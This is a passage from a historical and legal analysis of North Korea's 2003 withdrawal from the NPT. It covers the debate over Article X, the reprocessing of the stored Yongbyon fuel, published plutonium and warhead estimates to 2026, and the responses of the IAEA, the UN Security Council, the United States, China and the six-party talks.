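KCNA also accused the IAEA of taking orders from Washington. It said that in 1992 and 1993 agency officials had passed inspection results to the United States, then used American intelligence to demand access to military sites. It argued that opening those sites would have legalised enemy reconnaissance, since North Korea was still formally at war with the United States. The agency had used American satellite photographs, but its suspicions began with its own samples.

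North Korea's most important argument for its actions in December was that it had a "unique status". KCNA held that when the country suspended its first withdrawal in June 1993, its safeguards agreement was suspended too. It said that from then on North Korea owed the IAEA only enough access to check that nobody had diverted the known material, and that the Agreed Framework had confirmed this arrangement. KCNA quoted an American official and Blix, who had both described North Korea's position in similar words at the time.

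The IAEA never accepted this argument, which has a gap even if its premises are true. The seals and cameras at the pond were there to check that nobody had diverted the spent fuel. American delays might have justified North Korea in restarting its reactor, but they did not justify ending that check while it was still in the treaty.

### Who judges the reasons for leaving

Under Article X, a withdrawing state must give three months' notice and cite "extraordinary events." The text does not make clear whether anyone else can reject the state's reasons.

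Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, thought that others could judge a withdrawing state's reasons. Bunn had helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, and Timerbaev for the Soviet Union. They traced its withdrawal clause to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Britain and the United States had wanted that treaty to list the events that would justify leaving, such as a violation by another member. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred a general right based on sovereignty, and they compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events". For the NPT, the negotiators added a duty to send the notice and the reasons to the Security Council. When Brazil asked why, the American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace.

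By that standard, Bunn and Timerbaev found North Korea's reasons inadequate. In its 1993 notice, North Korea complained of a military exercise by American and South Korean forces and of bias among the inspectors. Those forces had held such exercises many times before, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Bunn and Timerbaev did not think that bias among inspectors, even if real, was the kind of event the clause was meant to cover.

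Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, read the clause differently. Because it applies if the state itself "decides" that its interests are in danger, Kirgis thought it did not matter whether North Korea's claims were objectively true. General international law might require the state to decide in good faith, but the NPT has no procedure for testing whether it did.

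Kirgis's reading fits the wording better. But the disagreement matters less in practice, because both sides agree that the Security Council can act against a threat to peace even if the withdrawal is lawful. The UN Charter gives the Council that power, and any permanent member can veto its use.

### The claim that one day was enough

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT without giving a new three months' notice. In the statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*, it declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal it had suspended in 1993. It had done so with one day of the notice period left, so by its reckoning it needed to give only one more day. Its UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, said that North Korea would be out of the treaty on 11 January and had no intention of making nuclear weapons, according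 to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003). In the statement, North Korea limited its nuclear activities to peaceful purposes "at this stage".

One objection is that this defeats the purpose of the notice. Bunn and Rhinelander argued in *NPT Withdrawal* that the three months exist to give the Security Council a chance to deal with a dangerous withdrawal. North Korea left the Council one day, which it could not have used. UN News (2003) reported on the day of the announcement that consultations on North Korea's letter would take place the following week.

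North Korea's stated reasons for withdrawing raise another difficulty. In 2003 it complained about the "axis of evil" and the threat of pre-emptive attack, neither of which was in the 1993 notice. Bunn and Timerbaev pointed out that a state relying on an old notice must also rely on the reasons in it. On their reading, North Korea could count the notice period from 1993 only if it relied on its 1993 complaints, and its 2003 complaints required a new notice period.

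Sources disagree about whether the 1993 notice met the requirements of Article X, which calls for notifying both the Security Council and all the treaty's other members. According to *Watch Report No.37* (2024), by the Japanese disarmament group Peace Depot, North Korea informed the Security Council but not all the members. Bunn and Timerbaev wrote that it had notified both.

ElBaradei held that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reported that most observers agreed and expected North Korea's withdrawal to take effect on 10 April. The treaty's depositaries, the United States, Russia and Britain, had made no statement to that effect.

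Kirgis was less sure. The clause reads as a promise to give notice rather than a condition of leaving, so a state that breaks the promise might still leave immediately but owe compensation to anyone harmed by the short notice. After 10 April, North Korea had given three months' notice by any count, so the only remaining objection was to its reasons for withdrawing.

### Why its status remains unsettled

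Whether the withdrawal was valid affects North Korea's remaining obligations. If it was valid, it ended the country's safeguards agreement and the IAEA's right to inspect. If it was invalid, North Korea's nuclear weapons break the treaty's central promise, as the website Hiroshima for Peace explains. Even a valid withdrawal would not excuse any earlier violations. The US State Department concluded in 2017 that North Korea was already violating the treaty when it announced its withdrawal.

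NPT members first had to face the question at a preparatory meeting in Geneva on 28 April 2003. The chairman, the Hungarian ambassador László Molnár, had consulted them and found that they disagreed. He announced that he would not open a debate, because it would only harm the meeting, and that he would keep North Korea's nameplate in his custody. The secretariat held it in the conference room, apart from the members' nameplates. The chairs in 2004 and 2005 also set the question aside, according to Peace Depot, and later conferences stopped discussing it. By 2007 North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon and the matter had moved to the Security Council.

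These conferences decide by consensus, and China and Russia opposed formal action on the withdrawal. The other members also had reasons to avoid a decision. Accepting the withdrawal would have conceded that a state could break its safeguards agreement and then leave with the material, while rejecting it would have left them with a member in open breach and no way to make it comply. Leaving the matter open let them demand that North Korea honour the treaty without deciding whether it was still a party.

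As a result, documents describe North Korea's NPT status inconsistently. In 2005 the G8 group of leading powers called on North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which implied that it was still a member. A draft conference document in 2022 called for it to return to the treaty, as though it had left. The treaty members' financial tables still list North Korea, with a note that its status is uncertain. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea* counts it as a party only from 1985 to 2003.

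North Korea has maintained since 2003 that it is no longer a party to the treaty. Its foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, told the G7 countries in 2023 that it had legally withdrawn twenty years earlier. In May 2026, North Korea declared that the treaty would not bind it "under any circumstances whatsoever" (Euronews, 2026).

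## 2003 to 2009: turning the stored fuel into weapons, and what outsiders could see

When the last inspectors left Yongbyon on 31 December 2002, the plutonium was still inside about 8,000 spent fuel rods, nearly all in bolted steel canisters under water. To make weapons from it, North Korea had to open the canisters, truck the rods to the reprocessing plant, start the plant, separate the plutonium, turn it into metal and build a device. North Korea said it had finished separating the plutonium by the end of June 2003, six months after the inspectors left. It tested its first device on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after they left.

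### How long each step should have taken

In January 2003 Wolfsthal estimated how long North Korea would need to empty the 400 canisters, which each weighed several hundred pounds. If all four of the pond's canning stations worked, he thought it could safely empty eight to ten canisters a day and finish in 40 to 50 days. But two stations were in poor condition or broken, and the North Korean crews had never used a third efficiently, so the job could take 160 to 200 days. He warned that these estimates were rough, because the technicians had cut corners before when they were in a hurry.

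*North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Squassoni, 2003), a report for the US Congress, estimated that the later steps would take five or six months in a fast case and as many as ten in a slow one. IAEA officials were more sceptical and thought North Korea might need two years to separate 25 kg of plutonium.

There were good reasons for doubt. The plant had never been shown to run at full scale. In the one run North Korea admitted to, in 1990, it lost almost 30% of the plutonium to the waste. An IAEA official who toured the plant in 1992 called it extremely primitive, and Alvarez expected spills, leaks and long shutdowns. But Squassoni wrote that North Korea had reportedly done maintenance at the plant in 2002, and cited a press report that it received 20 tons of tributyl phosphate, a solvent used in reprocessing, from China that December.

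The table sets these estimates beside the account that North Korean officials gave an American visitor a year later.

| Step | Estimates from 2003 | North Korea's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying the canisters | 40 to 200 days | No major problems; trucks took rods to the plant daily |
| Preparing the plant and the fuel | 1 to 3 months | Reprocessing began in mid-January, about two weeks after the inspectors left |
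| Separating the plutonium | 3 to 5 months | Five and a half months, ending in late June 2003 |
| Making metal and shaping it for a weapon | 1 to 2 months | Three months to install and prepare the equipment; no time given for the work itself |

North Korea's account is physically plausible. The officials said the plant could process 375 kg of uranium a day. The rods held about 50 tonnes of uranium, or 125 kg per canister, so the plant needed at most three canisters a day. By Wolfsthal's figures, each station could empty two or more a day, so two stations could have kept the plant supplied. The canisters would have delayed North Korea very little, since it could reprocess the first rods while the rest were still in the pond.

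### What outsiders could see in 2003

After the inspectors left, other governments depended on satellite images, air samples, the occasional defector and whatever North Korea chose to announce. American officials told Wolfsthal they were confident they could detect the start of reprocessing, and possibly the movement of the rods.

Outsiders could follow the reactor fairly easily because it gives off heat and its cooling tower produces a visible plume of steam. North Korea announced on 6 February that the reactor was running, and commercial satellite images showed activity there in March. Officials in the Bush administration and elsewhere had expected a restart to take 12 to 18 months, but North Korea had told the departing inspectors it would take one to two months, which was much closer.

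Reprocessing was harder to detect because it takes place inside a heavily shielded building. In late January American satellites detected trucks moving at Yongbyon, but nobody could confirm that they were carrying spent fuel. The Los Angeles Times' *Activity Seen at N. Korean Nuclear Plant* quoted an American source who said the "buzzing" around the reprocessing plant had gone on for some time without any sudden increase. Officials could not tell whether reprocessing had begun. In May a South Korean official told The Washington Times (2003) that a satellite photograph showed smoke rising from the laboratories there, but that there were no other signs, such as heat or traces of the chemicals used in reprocessing.

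The best remote evidence was krypton-85, a gas that forms in the fuel while the reactor is running and stays in the rods until someone cuts them up and dissolves them. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) described it as hard to contain or mask, and thought that the United States had detectors for it in South Korea, at sea and on aircraft. A detector many kilometres downwind shows that someone has dissolved fuel, but analysts have to work out the source from the weather, and they cannot tell from the gas how much plutonium the operators recovered or what they did with it.

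The first krypton tests in 2003 were inconclusive, but later ones suggested that North Korea had reprocessed some fuel. In mid-July, The Washington Times (2003) relayed Japanese reports that the Americans had detected krypton near Yongbyon. A week later, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Reportedly Operating Secret Nuclear Facility* (2003), American officials suspected that the gas came from a second, secret plant, although the evidence was not conclusive. South Korean officials played down that suspicion.

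North Korea's own statements did not settle the matter either. In April it announced that it was successfully reprocessing the rods, then softened the wording a week later. At talks in Beijing that month, according to American officials, it said it had already reprocessed all 8,000. In July it said it had finished on 30 June, which meant the Beijing claim had been false. The Mail & Guardian's *Secret nuclear plant detected in North Korea* (2003) reported that American officials thought the July claim might be a bluff too, because satellites had shown no activity at Yongbyon.

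Seven months after the expulsion, the United States had reason to think that North Korea had reprocessed some of the fuel, but did not know how much and was not sure where. While the seals were intact, outsiders had known that none of it had been reprocessed.

### Hecker's visit in January 2004

On 8 January 2004, a private American delegation led by John Lewis, a Stanford specialist on Asia, became the first outsiders to see the Yongbyon site, and spent almost seven hours there. The delegation included Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium expert and former director of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Hecker told a Senate committee what they had seen in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004).

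They went first to the reactor, where the control room displays and the steam from the cooling tower showed that it was running. Next door, a thin sheet of ice covered the spent fuel pond. The plates that had locked the canisters in place were gone, many canisters were missing and others were open. When Hecker pointed out that some were still closed, his hosts let him pick one at random. They opened it under water, and it was empty.

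This convinced Hecker that the rods had left the pond, but it did not prove that North Korea had reprocessed them. They could have been stored elsewhere, though he thought that would have been a serious safety hazard. He asked to see the building where rods enter the reprocessing plant, but his hosts refused, saying there was no activity or staff there.

At the plant, the delegation saw only a conference room and a third-floor corridor with shielded windows. The plant was in good repair, and the staff answered every question about the chemistry competently. Hecker concluded that they could have reprocessed all the rods in the time they claimed. But the plant was idle and clean, and he could neither confirm nor rule out that it had run in the first half of 2003.

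His hosts then brought a metal case into the conference room. It contained two glass jars. They said one held 150 grams of plutonium oxalate powder and the other 200 grams of plutonium metal. The metal was a small, thin-walled funnel, which they described as scrap from a casting. Hecker held the jar of metal in a gloved hand. It was heavy and slightly warm, though the building was unheated, and a radiation counter reacted to the box. All of this was consistent with plutonium, but he could not identify the metal for certain without simple tests that he had no means of doing there.

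He also could not tell when North Korea had made it. The centre's director correctly said that dating it would require measuring the americium, the method that in 1992 had exposed the undeclared reprocessing. The staff said they had mixed the new waste with the waste from 1990, which, if true, would make it harder for future inspectors to reconstruct either reprocessing run.

Hecker saw no evidence that North Korea could build a bomb. The foreign ministry officials wanted him to conclude that their country had a nuclear "deterrent", but he told them that this required a working device and a way to deliver it, as well as plutonium metal. He thought they had probably invited him because they feared that the United States did not believe their claims. But the vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, also worried that a firm finding might give Washington a pretext to attack. The visit provided useful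 evidence, but the hosts had reasons both to reveal and to withhold information, and they chose what the visitors saw.

### How much plutonium, and how many weapons

Albright and Brannan (2006) published the most careful estimate two and a half years later, in *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006*. They estimated that the rods had contained 27 to 29 kg of plutonium and that North Korea had separated 20 to 28 kg. For the upper figure, they assumed that North Korea had reprocessed every rod and lost very little plutonium. The lower figure reflects their confidence that it had reprocessed at least most of the rods. They relied on North Korean statements, satellite images and conversations with officials and experts in the United States, Japan and South Korea.

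The number of weapons depends on how much plutonium goes into each. At 8 kg per weapon, the IAEA's significant quantity, the separated plutonium was enough for two or three. But Squassoni noted that technical experts thought a weapon could be made with less than half that amount. Albright and Brannan assumed 4 to 5 kg per weapon and estimated four to seven weapons. The table shows the number of complete weapons under each assumption.

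| Plutonium per weapon | Weapons from 20 kg | Weapons from 28 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 2 | 3 |
| 6 kg | 3 | 4 |
| 5 kg | 4 | 5 |
| 4 kg | 5 | 7 |

North Korea would have had enough plutonium for its first bomb well before it finished reprocessing. Eight kilograms, one significant quantity, is 29% to 40% of the total. If North Korea separated the plutonium at a steady rate between mid-January and the end of June, it reached that amount in March 2003, two to three months after the inspectors left. It would then have had to turn the plutonium into metal. In March, American officials still could not say whether reprocessing had started.

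By North Korea's account, it finished separating the plutonium six months after the expulsion. Albright and Brannan dated the separation only to 2003 and 2004, so if that account was false, the work could have ended well over a year after the expulsion.

The uncertainty grew as the reactor kept running. North Korea shut it down in April 2005, probably to unload its fuel. Albright and Brannan thought this fuel contained 10 to 15 kg of plutonium, and by mid-2006 North Korea could have reprocessed anywhere from none to all of it. They estimated that North Korea had separated between 20 and 53 kg in total since the programme began, enough for 4 to 13 weapons.

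That range is 33 kg wide. The old dispute about how much plutonium North Korea separated before 1992 accounts for 10 kg of it. The other 23 kg comes from events after the inspectors left: 8 kg from doubt about how much it recovered from the stored rods, and 15 kg from doubt about the fuel it seems to have unloaded in 2005. Inspectors at the reprocessing plant could have settled most of this uncertainty by counting the rods going in and measuring the plutonium coming out.

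### From separated plutonium to the first test

A plutonium bomb needs an implosion design, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze the metal evenly from all sides. The simpler gun design, which fires one piece of material into another, does not work with plutonium. North Korea appears to have begun working on implosion long before the freeze. Squassoni reported that American satellites had detected high-explosive tests in 1986 with patterns associated with implosion, although North Korea said the tests were for civilian use. The inspectors at Yongbyon had never monitored weapon design, so the freeze gave outsiders little idea of how far that work had progressed.

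On 10 February 2005 North Korea announced that it had made nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Twenty months later, it tested one underground in the north-east of the country. Outsiders had much less doubt about the test, because seismic stations abroad recorded the explosion and the United States found radioactive debris in air samples taken two days later. American intelligence put the yield at less than a kiloton (the equivalent of a thousand tons of conventional explosive). The Nagasaki bomb yielded about 20 kilotons. North Korea had reportedly told China to expect about four, so the device probably fell far short of its design.

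The test shows only that North Korea could produce a nuclear explosion by October 2006 at the latest. The 45 months between the expulsion and the test are a poor measure of how long it needed to build a bomb. It might have had a device earlier and not tested it for political reasons, and the CIA thought that it already had one or two weapons made with plutonium from before 1992. However, the test's low yield suggests that its engineers still had problems to solve in 2006.

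A few months later, Albright's institute estimated that North Korea had 28 to 50 kg of plutonium usable in weapons, enough for four to eight crude warheads, according to Fox News' *North Korea Has Enough Plutonium for 4 to 8 Nuclear Warheads*. The institute thought that as much as 99% of this plutonium came from reprocessing since late 2002.

### The inspectors' return and the second expulsion

In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down and seal its plants at Yongbyon and to invite the IAEA back, in return for fuel oil. The agency would have the same role it had between 1994 and 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). North Korea closed the reactor and the reprocessing plant in July, and inspectors returned that month.

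The second freeze started from a worse position than the first. In 1994 almost all the plutonium outsiders knew about was in a pond where inspectors could watch it. By 2007 North Korea had separated most of it and kept it away from the inspectors. They could verify that the plants were idle, but not how much plutonium the country had or where it was.

In the next phase, North Korea agreed to go further than the first freeze and disable the plutonium plants by 31 December 2007 (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Disablement meant removing or breaking enough equipment to make a restart slow, without dismantling the plants. The work ran past the deadline, and in June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews.

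North Korea also declared how much plutonium it had. Late in 2007 a Japanese newspaper reported a figure of about 30 kg. Albright, Brannan and Shire (2008), in *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration*, took this to mean plutonium separated from the Yongbyon reactor's fuel. Hecker (2008), in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)*, compared the same figure with his own estimate of 40 to 50 kg. In June 2008 North Korea reportedly declared 37 kg, still 3 to 13 kg less than Hecker's estimate. A gap of 13 kg would be more than one and a half significant quantities. Inspectors could not tell whether the gap reflected processing losses, errors in the outside estimates or hidden plutonium.

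North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned it for a rocket launch. Within two weeks it announced that it had resumed reprocessing. The fuel this time was the load left in the reactor when it shut down in 2007. Albright and Brannan had projected in 2006 that this load would contain 10 to 15 kg of plutonium. North Korea carried out its second nuclear test on 25 May, less than six weeks after ordering the inspectors out. It could test so soon because it already had separated plutonium and a tested design, and needed nothing from the plants the inspectors had been watching.

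Disablement delayed the reactor much longer than the reprocessing plant. The reprocessing plant resumed work almost immediately, but the reactor had lost its cooling tower and did not run again until 2013. So for about four years, North Korea could separate plutonium from the spent fuel it already had but could not make more in that reactor.

### The arsenal in 2026

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). It recognises reprocessing mainly by smoke from the coal-fired plant that supplies the steam and deliveries of chemicals. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) used such signs to follow a reprocessing campaign that year, and estimated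 that it yielded 4 to 6 kg of plutonium.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) includes an estimate by other experts that North Korea had about 40 kg of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, after accounting for what it used in six nuclear tests. That is five significant quantities, or enough for eight to ten weapons at 4 to 5 kg each. The same experts put the country's highly enriched uranium at between 330 and 1,860 kg. The range is wide partly because nobody outside the country knows how many enrichment plants there are or how they have run.

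Kristensen and Korda estimated that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads and had enough material for at least 90. Unless its designs use very little plutonium, most of these warheads must depend on uranium. The fuel it seized in 2002 supplied its first tested weapons but could account for only a small part of the present arsenal.

Other estimates vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists also estimated about 60 warheads in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, but this is not independent confirmation because Kristensen and Korda also publish their estimates through the Federation. In April, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke of a few dozen, Euronews reported. At the high end, Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, reported a think tank's estimate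 based on production rates and the plants' recent expansion.

Governments rarely say how many nuclear weapons North Korea has, but in August 2026 President Donald Trump said it had 57. The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that a day later South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, and that he afterwards attributed this estimate to a private research institute.

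North Korea is still accumulating material for more weapons. In November 2026 Grossi said that it had built an extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). Construction had begun in mid-September, and the exterior was complete by late October.

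## 2003 to 2026: what other states did about it

Other governments heard about the broken seals almost immediately, but the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. The table lists the main responses and how much plutonium North Korea had probably separated from the stored rods by each date. These amounts assume that North Korea reprocessed the rods at a steady pace from mid-January to the end of June 2003, as it said it did, and separated 20 to 28 kg in total, as Albright and Brannan estimate.

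| Date | Response | Days since North Korea cut the seals at the pond | Plutonium separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2003 | IAEA Board calls on North Korea to restore the monitoring | 15 | None |
| 12 February 2003 | Board refers the case to the Security Council | 52 | 3 to 5 kg |
| 9 April 2003 | Council members express "concern" | 108 | 10 to 14 kg |
| 27 August 2003 | Six-party talks open in Beijing | 248 | 20 to 28 kg |
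| 14 October 2006 | Council imposes sanctions | 1,392 | 20 to 28 kg, some of it probably used in the test five days earlier |

### The referral

In a January resolution, the Board warned that North Korea would be in further non-compliance unless it let the agency do its work. ElBaradei tried repeatedly to open talks, without success. On 12 February the Board voted 31 to 0 to refer the case to the Security Council, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Board reported that the agency could no longer verify that nobody had diverted the material to weapons, and stressed that it wanted a peaceful solution (IAEA, 2003).

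The agency had no stronger measure available, and its members did not want the Council to use one yet. ElBaradei told reporters that everybody agreed it was not the time for enforcement (Aita, *North Korea Nuclear Issue Sent to U.N. Security Council*, 2003). Russia thought even the referral was premature. Its foreign ministry said Russia would have voted in favour if the United States and North Korea had been holding direct talks in New York (Disarmament Diplomacy, *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, 2003).

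### The Security Council in spring 2003

The Council considered the IAEA's report in a short closed meeting on 19 February and referred it to experts from its fifteen member states. UN News' *Security Council refers IAEA letter on DPR of Korea to experts first* reported that the Council's president, the German ambassador Gunter Pleuger, explained that the matter was important and very complicated. A diplomat on the Council told Reuters that they had received a ball unlike any they had seen, so they were handing it to experts and would keep studying it.

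American officials wanted only a statement condemning North Korea for leaving the NPT, restarting its reactor and preparing to reprocess, according to RFE/RL (2003). One of the US ambassadors at the UN had said in February that sanctions were not an issue for the moment. Du Preez and Potter noted that China and Russia had objected to any Council involvement during the experts' consultations. On 8 April the two countries blocked the statement at a meeting of the five permanent members. Nobody put a resolution to a vote, so neither had to cast a veto.

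The next day, a day before most observers expected the withdrawal to take effect, the Council's president told reporters that members had expressed their concern and would follow developments. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, called this "an acceptable outcome" (Lederer, *Security Council refuses to condemn North Korea*, 2003). North Korea had said several times that it would treat UN sanctions as a declaration of war.

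Bunn and Rhinelander put most of the blame on China, which had also weakened the Council's response in 1993. They argued that the Council could at least have ordered North Korea to keep complying with the treaty while the Council examined the reasons for withdrawal. It had a precedent in a 1992 declaration by the leaders of its member states that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened international peace. North Korea would very likely have ignored such an order, as it had the Council's milder request ten years earlier. But the order would have made the reprocessing a breach of a binding decision and given governments that wanted to apply pressure firmer legal ground.

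### Why the United States did not strike

On 31 December 2002, the day the last inspectors left, President Bush told reporters that the dispute was a diplomatic showdown, not a military one (Los Angeles Times, 2003). In March 2003, he said that the United States would have to act militarily if diplomacy failed, though only as a last choice. The Pentagon sent long-range bombers to Guam, but officials described them as a deterrent in case North Korea acted while American forces were busy in Iraq. Zenko concluded in *Nuclear Weapons* that the administration never seriously considered a pre-emptive attack. He quoted an official who said in December 2002 that none of the United States' military options were good.

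The greatest obstacle to a military strike was the risk to Seoul. Bruner (2003) reported in *North Korean Crisis*, written for the US Congress, that the city had some 10 million people and lay as little as 25 miles from the border, near which North Korea had deployed about two-thirds of its forces. North Korea could shell the city in reply to even a limited strike. South Korea was therefore unlikely to support one, and its president-elect, Roh Moo-hyun, said in February 2003 that he opposed even considering it. The US Army also had few troops to spare for a Korean war, because it had forces in Afghanistan and the Balkans and invaded Iraq in March.

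Planners also could not be sure of hitting the plutonium. As long as the rods lay in the pond, a precise airstrike could have entombed them. Early in 2003, The Wall Street Journal's *A Scary Thought* warned that North Korea was trucking the rods away, perhaps to caves where nobody could find them. On 5 March, a group of former Clinton officials, including William Perry, said the rods were moving out of reach of inspectors and airstrikes.

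North Korea later said the trucks went only as far as the reprocessing plant. If that is true, much of the plutonium was probably still at Yongbyon that spring, and bombs could have buried it there. But Washington did not know this, and a strike might have missed the plutonium and still started a war. It would also have left intact any weapons North Korea had made from plutonium separated before 1992.

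In April 2003, Sheridan reported in *US Plan to Bomb North Korea*, citing Australian sources, that the Pentagon had drawn up detailed plans to attack Yongbyon and the artillery facing Seoul if North Korea went ahead with reprocessing. By its own account, North Korea had already been reprocessing for three months. American officials still disagreed about whether reprocessing had begun, so they could not have known when to carry out such a plan.

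### Chinese pressure and the six-party talks

China supplied most of North Korea's oil, which gave it more leverage than any other country, but it was slow to use it. Gulf News' *Why China will not act on North Korea* recounts what happened according to Bush's memoirs. In October 2002 China's president, Jiang Zemin, told Bush that North Korea was Bush's problem. In January 2003 Bush warned Jiang that Japan might build nuclear weapons, and China still did nothing. It responded only after Bush raised the possibility of a military strike in February. Bush had an interest in crediting his own threat, but the dates are consistent with his account. Reuters reported that China cut off the oil for three days after a North Korean missile test on 10 March. China officially called the interruption unintentional.

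In April China hosted talks between American and North Korean officials in Beijing, and in August it expanded them to include South Korea, Japan and Russia. Much of the delay came from a dispute about who should attend. North Korea wanted to deal only with the United States, which it saw as the only threat to its survival. The Bush administration insisted on including the neighbours, partly because it thought the two-way deal of 1994 had turned out badly. Romberg and Swaine (2003) countered in *A Greater Danger* that although the problem was international, any solution had to begin with talks between the United States and North Korea. By its own account, North Korea had finished reprocessing the rods before all six countries met.

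The talks produced their most ambitious text in September 2005. North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes and return to the NPT, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking. The six governments left the order of steps vague and agreed to discuss North Korea's demand for a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". That same month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of handling illicit North Korean money, and about $24 million in North Korean funds was soon frozen there. North Korea stayed away from the talks for most of the following year. In July 2006 it launched several missiles, and the Council condemned the launches and urged it to return to the talks.

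The 2007 shutdown of Yongbyon was the talks' main achievement, but the parties then disagreed over how inspectors would check North Korea's declaration. The IAEA reported that in September 2008 North Korea asked it to remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant and told inspectors they would have no further access there. The following month the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, as North Korea had demanded, but the six governments never agreed on written rules for verification. North Korea walked out in April 2009, and the talks have not resumed. The talks stopped the reactor for several years but did not recover any plutonium. Zenko cites an estimate that the stockpile grew from enough for one or two bombs in 2003 to enough for between seven and eleven when Bush left office in January 2009.

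### Sanctions, and the end of the expert panel

The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 five days after the 2006 test. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, missile and nuclear goods, and luxuries, and demanded that the country return to the NPT and accept safeguards. China and Russia stressed that it did not authorise military enforcement, and China had reservations about stopping North Korean ships.

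Bush later wrote that this pressure worked, because North Korea agreed four months later to shut its reactor. 38 North's *Bush on North Korea* (2010) disputes his version. The United States also made concessions. In January 2007 its envoy met his North Korean counterpart in Berlin for two-way talks, which Washington had long resisted, and in March Washington agreed to release the money in Macau. Because North Korea faced sanctions and received concessions in the same period, the shutdown is weak evidence that either one works alone.

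After the second test, in 2009, the Council tightened the sanctions and set up a panel of experts to investigate violations. The harshest measures came in 2016 and 2017, after four more tests and a run of long-range missile launches. The Council banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, and told other countries to send North Korean workers home. These sanctions evidently hurt North Korea. In February 2019, sixteen years after the seizure, Kim Jong Un, Kim Jong Il's son and successor, met President Trump in Hanoi and offered to dismantle plants at Yongbyon if the United States would lift most of these sanctions. Trump thought the offer was too small because North Korea had other nuclear sites.

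The agreement among the permanent members did not last. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions over missile launches. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April. The United States and South Korea had accused Russia of buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine, and the panel had been looking into reports of such purchases. The sanctions remain in force. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed their own monitoring team in October 2024, but it has no UN mandate, and Russia and China are not members.

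### Why the alarm led to so little

The treaty and the IAEA's statute specify whom to notify of a violation, but not how to respond to it. In January 2003, governments therefore first had to choose a forum, demands and a penalty. More than eight months passed between the breaking of the seals and the first six-party meeting, which was longer than North Korea said it needed to separate the plutonium.

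Any strong response also needed the consent of a government with good reasons to refuse. China shares a long border with North Korea and, according to a 2005 analysis published by the American think tank Foreign Policy In Focus, cared more about keeping the country from collapse than about denying it a bomb. China could veto any resolution in the Security Council. A blockade without the Council's approval would still have required China and Russia to close their borders, as Bruner pointed out. South Korea would have suffered most in a war.

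Waiting, by contrast, had few immediate drawbacks. USIP, a research institute funded by Congress, weighed a policy of temporarily tolerating North Korea's activities. This would have let Washington concentrate on Iraq and avoid rewarding bad behaviour, but made the programmes harder to reverse later. That later difficulty was the more serious effect, but also the easier one to put off thinking about. Reprocessing happened out of sight, and until the 2006 test a government reluctant to act could argue that the facts were unclear.

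### Did the treaty fail?

Henry Sokolski, who ran an American non-proliferation centre, argued that the rules lacked penalties. In the Arms Control Association's *Pyongyang*, written in 2003, he accepted that North Korea had a right to leave the NPT but held that it was still liable for what it had done as a member. If it went unpunished, he warned, other governments would conclude that building nuclear weapons was worthwhile. He proposed cutting off the North Korean military's foreign income, including drug sales in Japan that he put at several hundred million dollars a year. He opposed both bombing the country and signing the non-aggression treaty it wanted. He also wanted an end to work on the two light-water reactors, which continued for months after North Korea left the NPT, until KEDO suspended it in December 2003.

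None of this could have stopped the seizure. North Korea already had the fuel and the plant, and it needed less than six months, whereas lost income would have taken years to have an effect. Sokolski conceded that his measures would not remove the North Korean threat. They are better suited to deterring the next government, which would need to expect the penalty before it cut any seals.

Peh and Park argue that it makes more sense to judge the NPT and the IAEA by whether they expose violations, since neither has any power to enforce. They think critics who say the treaty failed are holding it to the wrong standard. Nobody can punish a violation they do not know about. Exposure also makes punishment easier to organise, since many governments will trust an impartial inspectorate when they would not trust a rival's intelligence service. Peh and Park's counterexample is Iraq, whose secret weapons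 programme went undetected before 1991.

Their best evidence comes from 1993 and 1994. The Council based its appeal to North Korea on the Board's finding, and the United States used the agency's judgement to justify its proposal for sanctions. The crisis ended in a deal that kept the fuel under monitoring for eight years. This probably could not have happened without the inspectors, though they were not the only cause.

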